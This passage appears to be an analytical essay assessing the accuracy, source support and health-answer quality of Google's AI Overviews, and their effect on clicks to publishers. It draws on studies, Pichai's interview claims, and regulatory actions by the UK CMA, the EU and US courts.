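The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to test the accuracy of AI Overviews, and published the results in April 2026. According to the Miami Herald's reprint, *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, Oumi used 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. AI Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and 91% in February 2026, after it upgraded to Gemini 3.

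Google said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people actually search for. Webb (2026) replied in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that Gemini models score within about 3% of their SimpleQA results on a corrected version that Google made. That answers the objection about errors, but the corrected version is a subset of the same questions, so it doesn't answer the objection about what people search for. Everyday searches are probably easier, so 9% may overstate how often AI Overviews get them wrong. But Oumi checked only the fact each question asked for, so an answer could pass with a false detail elsewhere.

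The Times also reported that Google was giving tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Applying a 9% error rate to 5 trillion searches a year gives about 51 million an hour, but only if every search produces an AI Overview. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) found AI Overviews for 51.5% of a sample of real users' queries, which would reduce the estimate to about 26 million. Xu and colleagues found them for only 13.7% of the trending searches they collected, which would give about 7 million. All these estimates are rough, because they apply an error rate from difficult questions to all searches.

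Mistakes in the Times article show that the problems of 2024 haven't disappeared. Google linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists Yo-Yo Ma, but said there was no record of his induction. The BBC podcaster Thomas Germain wrote a blog post ranking himself first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists, based on a championship he had made up, and a day later Google repeated the ranking. As with the rocks, one page had filled a data void, but this time he had filled it on purpose. Google replied, much as it had in 2024, that most such examples came from unrealistic searches.

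### How often the sources support the answers

Oumi also used its own AI model to check whether the sources supported the answers in 1,609 of the February results. Webb reported that 39% of the AI Overviews were both correct and fully supported. Another 52% gave the correct answer but included at least one unsupported claim.

The Times reported that the share of correct answers with incomplete support had risen from 37% to 56% after the change to Gemini 3. Webb's account shows that this comparison used only 158 queries and the percentages refer to all of them, not just the correct answers. Among correct answers, the share rose from about 42% to 60%. Oumi also compared claims with the passages Google had highlighted, so it could miss support elsewhere on a page. The company sells technology for building models like the one it used to judge the answers, which gives it an interest in finding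 a problem.

Xu and colleagues reached a much more favourable result. They split their AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and used a language model to compare each one with the full text of the cited pages. They found that 11% of the claims lacked proper support: 7% appeared on none of the cited pages, 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page, and the sources disagreed with one another on 1.4%.

Even 11% may be too high. The researchers did not read cited social media pages, and the figure would fall to about 5% if those pages had supported every doubtful claim in the answers that cited them. Weather forecasts also changed before the researchers could save the pages. But a supported claim can still be false, and about half of the searches were about sport, so the result may not apply to harder subjects.

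### Health answers

In January 2026, Google removed some health summaries after a Guardian investigation, according to UDLAP Observatorio Global's *Google removes some of its AI summaries*. Google defended the system's overall reliability, saying it used reputable sources and had its own clinicians assess disputed cases. Investigations like this can find dangerous answers but can't show how common those answers are.

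Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this more broadly in *Does the Citation Matter?* In September 2026 they entered 3,611 health questions into Google and got an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians list what a good answer to each question should include and avoid. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. In an earlier sample, its grades had matched physicians' grades slightly more closely than the physicians' grades matched one another.

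The AI Overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, so the score doesn't mean that 46% of the answers were false. Google did well on emergencies, referring people to care with appropriate urgency in 95% of 413 cases.

More worryingly, Google made at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that physicians had specifically said to avoid in 22% of 2,065 answers. This isn't an error rate for all health searches, because it covers only questions for which physicians had identified such claims. The questions were also much longer than typical Google searches, with a median of 31 words. But people with complicated medical problems may well write questions like these, and a bad answer could harm them most.

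Agnoli and colleagues estimated that cited pages supported only 57% of the statements linked to them, with a wide margin of error (45% to 69%). In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the answer included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages. Xu and colleagues had found support for 95% of health claims, but in a sample of only 74 AI Overviews on trending searches. The studies used different questions and different models to judge support, so the gap between their results doesn't show that quality declined.

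Agnoli and colleagues also found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported an answer and how accurate or complete it was. Answers without links scored about as well as those with them. One possible explanation, which Sanger had suggested, is that the model writes from its training and Google adds sources afterwards. Another is that the web pages are out of date or disagree. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but either would make links a weaker safeguard than Pichai had suggested.

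### The best Chromebook

Some AI Overviews mislead without stating anything false. In 2026, Patel again showed Pichai a search for "best Chromebook", as he had in 2024. Search Engine Journal reported that this time the AI Overview confidently recommended one, while a Reddit result and a New York Times result below it each gave a different answer.

This question has no single correct answer, so a test like SimpleQA can't measure how well Google handles it. A test of whether sources support the answer might not reveal a problem either, since a page somewhere probably recommends the same laptop. But the reader doesn't learn that reviewers disagree, which a list of links would have made obvious.

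Pichai suggested that Google might have personalised the result for Patel, but called it "probably more opinionated than it should be" for that query. He said he expected the product to improve.

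## Has Google kept sending visitors to websites, as Pichai said it would?

Pichai made a different claim about traffic in each Decoder interview. In 2023 he said that Google was designing its AI answers to include links to websites. In 2024 he said that people who saw a link were more likely to click it if it was inside an AI Overview than if it was outside one. In 2025 he said that Google was sending better visits to a wider range of sites, and would still send "a lot of traffic" in five years.

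By 2026, Pichai was also explaining why some clicks had disappeared. According to Search Engine Journal, he said low-quality clicks "get filtered out" as the technology improves, and bounce clicks, where people return to the search results almost immediately, were declining. But he strongly disagreed that Google would stop sending visitors altogether. *Google's CEO Was Asked If Companies Should Plan for 'Zero' Search Traffic* (Small, 2026) quotes him telling Patel, "It hasn't happened in the last many years."

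### More clicks for a page, fewer for the web

The 2024 claim can be true even if websites lose visitors overall. In an invented example of 1,000 searches without an AI Overview, one page gets 50 clicks and all other websites get 550. With an AI Overview that links to the page, the page gets 60 clicks and the other websites get 290, so total clicks fall from 600 to 350.

Google's wording makes the claim hard to interpret. At the launch of AI Overviews, Reid (2024) wrote in *Generative AI in Search* that links in them got "more clicks than if the page had appeared as a traditional web listing" for the same query. She didn't say whether that listing would be below an AI Overview or on a page without one. A listing below an AI Overview would be much easier to outperform, because the overview has already pushed it down and may have answered the question. She also didn't say how high the page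 would have ranked. A page that would have ranked ninth probably gains from a link at the top, but one that would have ranked first may not.

### Google's "relatively stable" total

In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, published in August, Reid (2025) said that total organic clicks, meaning clicks on unpaid results, had been "relatively stable" over the past year. She also said Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", which she defined as those where people don't quickly go back. She said reports of large losses relied on flawed methods, isolated examples, and changes that came before the AI features.

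Reid gave no figures and didn't say whether clicks to Google's own YouTube counted. She acknowledged that some sites were losing traffic while others gained it, and named forums, videos and podcasts among those gaining.

The number of visits Google sends to websites depends on how many searches people make and how many clicks each search produces. Google says people are searching more, so the total could hold steady even if clicks per search fell. Outsiders can't count Google's searches, but they can measure what people do after making one.

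### Clicks per search

In July 2025, the Pew Research Center published one of the first large studies of how often people click through to websites when Google shows an AI Overview. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same data, describes how the researchers tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the AI Overview on about 1% of visits. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after visiting a page with an AI Overview (26%) than after visiting a page without one (16%).

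These figures don't prove that AI Overviews caused the difference. Google tends to show the overviews for questions, and people who ask questions may click less because they only want a quick fact. The gap remained when the researchers accounted for the length and form of each query and for differences between people, but they couldn't fully account for what people wanted from a search. They also collected the results pages in April, so some people may have seen different pages when they searched in March.

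Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing tools, estimated that AI Overviews reduced the click-through rate of the top-ranked page by 34.5% in April 2025 and by 58% in February 2026. These estimates don't cover all the traffic Google sends. They have a similar weakness to Pew's, because searches with AI Overviews differ from those without.

An experiment can avoid this problem. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the US who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and had them install a browser extension. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension hid AI Overviews for two weeks and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95% of people in these two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

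About 42% of searches triggered an AI Overview. In those searches, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't, a reduction of 38%. The count included clicks on links inside the AI Overview, so those links didn't make up for the loss. In searches that triggered no AI Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, so a general difference in their clicking habits is unlikely to explain the gap. In a revised analysis, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8%.

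This is the best evidence that AI Overviews themselves reduce clicks, but it doesn't mean websites lost 38% of their visits from Google. In 1,000 searches like those in the study, about 420 would trigger an AI Overview, reducing clicks by around 97 in total. Without AI Overviews, all 1,000 searches would have produced roughly 630 clicks, so the overall loss is about 15%. People would have to search about 18% more to offset that loss.

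Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how often the two groups searched. But their two-week study was too short to show whether AI Overviews have gradually led people to search more, as Google says. People may also behave differently on phones.

The loss came almost entirely from searches with the AI Overview at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of AI Overviews. When the overview appeared lower, people clicked on websites as often as they did without it. That may be partly because Google puts AI Overviews lower for different kinds of searches, but it suggests that Google could send more visitors to websites by changing the layout.

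Agarwal and Sen also sent a third group to AI Mode for every search. Those who kept using it clicked on websites much less than people using ordinary search. But many dropped out or bypassed the extension, so those who remained may not have been typical. The result still matters because so many people use AI Mode, which Google said in June 2026 had more than a billion monthly users.

Lazuk (2026) reports in *Examining New Research* that a second experiment, by Stephanie Wang and colleagues, also found that AI in search reduced visits to publishers without improving people's experience.

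### Were the lost clicks worth having?

Pichai's remark about bounce clicks suggests that websites may mainly be losing visits of little value. This is plausible for some searches. Someone who only wants the date of the next full moon, Reid's example, won't read much of the page that gives it.

If most of the lost clicks were bounces, the remaining clicks should have a noticeably lower bounce rate. Suppose 100 searches without AI Overviews produce 61 clicks, of which 30 are bounces. If AI Overviews remove 23 clicks, all of them bounces, then 7 of the remaining 38 clicks are bounces, and the bounce rate falls from 49% to 18%.

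In their updated experiment, Agarwal and Sen found no measurable difference in bounce rates, time on the site or returns to search, Southern (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*. They could have missed a small improvement, but the lost clicks seem to have been about as good as the ones that remained. Pichai may still be right that bounce clicks are going down, because they would also fall if all clicks did.

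### Visits to particular sites

Wikipedia publishes data on how many visitors arrive from search engines, so researchers can study actual visits there. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares around 500,000 English articles with their German versions, and makes the same comparison for French. AI Overviews became standard in the US in May 2024 but didn't reach most German and French readers that year.

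Average monthly search visits to the English articles fell from 4,222 before the launch to 3,559 in the rest of 2024, a drop of 15.7%. But visits to the German versions also fell, by 10.8%, so AI Overviews can't explain most of the English decline. The English articles lost an extra 5.45% of visits compared with the German versions, and an extra 4.82% compared with the French. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that this extra loss amounts to about 100 million visits a month.

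The effect on searches that showed an AI Overview was probably larger, since only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US and Google showed AI Overviews for only some searches. But something else, such as faster adoption of chatbots, could have affected English-language readers more from May 2024. Google disputes the study's measure of referrals, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026).

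Some sites may have benefited from AI Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research that found more comments and commenters in Reddit communities after exposure to the feature. This fits Pichai's claim that people are going to a wider range of sources, though comment counts don't measure visits, and Reddit is a large site.

Publishers report much larger losses than Wikipedia's. AllMind's *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted*, a summary of figures from the analytics company Chartbeat, reports a 34% fall in referrals over a year. Small publishers lost 60%, medium ones 47% and large ones 22%. Pichai didn't provide this kind of breakdown in 2024, and it supports Patel's concern about small sites. But the figures cover only publishers, and the losses could also come from ranking changes or from readers moving to social media and chatbots.

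A UK publishers' trade body tried to rule out ranking changes as the cause of lower click-through rates. Many of its members' brands reported that these rates had fallen by 10% to 25% in a year even where their search rankings were stable, according to Digiday. The trade body collected these figures to persuade a regulator to act, so they may not be typical.

AI Overviews are probably only one reason websites get fewer visitors from Google. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025, but AI Overviews didn't launch until two years into that period. The article also reports that up to 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a website. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, about half of searches ended that way even without an AI Overview.

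However, the marketing software company Semrush found that the share of searches with AI Overviews that ended without a click fell from more than 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October, according to AdExchanger. People may have learned to click more, or Google may have started showing AI Overviews for searches that were more likely to lead to a click anyway.

### Planning for zero

In the 2026 interview, Patel quoted Roger Lynch, chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast. Lynch had said that search traffic fell more each year than the company had forecast, so he had told his teams to "assume there is no search".

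Pichai replied he was in no position to tell such an iconic publisher how to plan its business. He said people were turning to podcasts and user-generated content, and publishers were adapting, as Google also had to. He added that Google had put more links in its AI features. If Condé Nast made high-quality content that people liked, he expected Google's products to reflect that.

The two positions are compatible. Lynch gave his teams a cautious planning rule, which makes sense after several overly optimistic forecasts, even if traffic never reaches zero. Pichai is right that Google still sends visitors, but he didn't tell Lynch how many to expect, and a business can fail long before those visits stop. Vox Media, then The Verge's owner, began selling parts of its business that month and blamed the "decimation of search traffic", according to UCLA Anderson Review.

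### The data Patel asked for

Google took more than two years to give site owners part of what Patel had asked for in 2024. In June 2026, it began testing separate Search Console reports on AI features. The reports included impressions (how often a site's links appeared) and the pages, countries and devices involved, according to Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026). They became available worldwide on 31 August, still without click data, as Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide* noted.

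On 1 December 2026, Google added clicks and click-through rates for AI Overviews and AI Mode to Search Console (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*). According to the British Copyright Council, a UK regulator had already required Google to give publishers data on how people engage with their content in AI features. It is therefore hard to attribute the change only to Google's incentives, which Pichai had asked Patel to trust.

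Site owners can now count their clicks from AI features in Search, but the figures combine AI Overviews and AI Mode. They don't include featured snippets, which Patel had also wanted Google to report separately.

Google also released one figure for the web as a whole, saying that half of the sites that appear in its AI search features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) checked websites he had access to, which he acknowledged weren't a fair sample, and found that most didn't have a higher rate in the AI features. AI impressions had risen for all of them, but the click-through rate had fallen for most.

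Google's figure supports Pichai less than it seems to, because it means the other half did no better in AI features. It also doesn't test the 2024 claim, which compared the same page in two positions for the same query. As Wilson-Beales points out, the reports can't show how much traffic AI has displaced. To show that, Google would have to publish results from its own experiments with and without AI Overviews, or at least its total clicks and searches over time.

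### Leaving AI Overviews without leaving Search

Since 31 August 2026, website owners worldwide have been able to keep their content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode while staying in ordinary search results. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* says that a site's choice won't affect its ranking elsewhere in Search. The setting doesn't cover AI training, which owners still control through Google-Extended.

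The UK dispute over such an opt-out was a regulator's proceeding, not a lawsuit as Patel described it. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had given Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA set rules for the company. On 3 June 2026, it required Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their content in AI features (*Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026). Google announced its opt-out the same day. For now the setting applies to a whole site, but Search Engine Journal reported that Google has until March 2027 to offer controls for individual pages.

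The CMA expects the opt-out to help publishers negotiate payment. But when a publisher opts out, Google can still write an AI Overview from other sites and show it above the publisher's ordinary link. The publisher then loses any clicks from the AI Overview without regaining most of the clicks it had already lost to it.

The amount of traffic a site loses by opting out of Google's AI features probably varies widely. Links inside AI Overviews produced about 8% of all clicks in Agarwal and Sen's data. Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, reported on a site that opted out to measure the effect and estimated that AI features had provided 21% of its clicks from Google. The site's ordinary listings may have gained some clicks after it opted out.

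The opt-out would put more pressure on Google if many good sites left together, but Google may be making that less likely by paying publishers. Tobitt (2026) reported in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* that publishers with new Google deals can't opt out of AI indexing.

### The EU and US cases

The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in 2025, partly because publishers could not keep their content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to the Chinese trade report *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (CBINEWS, 2026). Google's worldwide opt-out may resolve that complaint, but not the one about lost traffic. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) reports that the Commission was still examining Google's AI search in November 2026, as were regulators in Brazil and India.

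US publishers have had less success. In September 2025, Judge Mehta, who had earlier found that Google illegally monopolised search, declined to order an opt-out. He accepted that publishers faced new challenges from AI but said he had heard no testimony from any of them, and that there could be "no cure without evidence". Radsch, of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argues that Agarwal and Sen have now provided that evidence, though too late for that case.

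The separate lawsuits by Chegg and Penske might have failed even with better evidence of lost clicks, because Google had never agreed to send them visitors.
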